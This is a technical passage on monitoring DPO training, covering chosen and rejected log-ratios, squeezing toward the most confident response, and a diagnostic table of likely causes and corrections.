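The margin alone does not show displacement, so a DPO run should log the log-ratio log π/π_ref separately for chosen and rejected responses, on both training and held-out pairs. Standard trainers multiply these log-ratios by β and report them as the chosen and rejected rewards. A chosen reward of −2 at β = 0.1 therefore means that the response's log-probability is 20 nats lower than under the reference model. Over 200 tokens, this makes each token about 10% less likely on average, which may be harmless. It also helps to log the share of chosen responses whose probability has fallen, because an average can hide a group with severe drops.

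Two further measurements show where the probability went. Luo and colleagues plot the log-probability of the model's most confident response alongside those of the chosen and rejected responses, and a steep rise for the most confident response indicates squeezing. Judging samples from the current policy shows whether the displacement is benign. For safety training, the samples should include responses to prompts for which the original model already gave two refusals.

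| Chosen | Rejected | Other signs | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Samples improve | Training works as intended | None |
| Falls slightly | Falls | Samples improve | Benign displacement | None |
| Falls | Falls | Samples get worse; pairs have high CHES scores | Responses too similar | Remove those pairs, or add a likelihood term |
| Falls | Falls steeply | Most confident response rises; text repeats | Push on responses that are already improbable | Taper the rejected coefficient, or sample new pairs |
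| Rises | Rises | Margin stalls | Too much imitation | Reduce α, or raise a lowered baseline |

If REINFORCE on stale samples suddenly collapses with the average reward as the baseline, that is a reason to lower the baseline, starting with 0.1 for rewards of +1 and −1. In DPO, when the data allow it, removing or replacing pairs is a better first step than using unequal coefficients for the chosen and rejected responses, because it may not move the optimum and unequal coefficients generally do.
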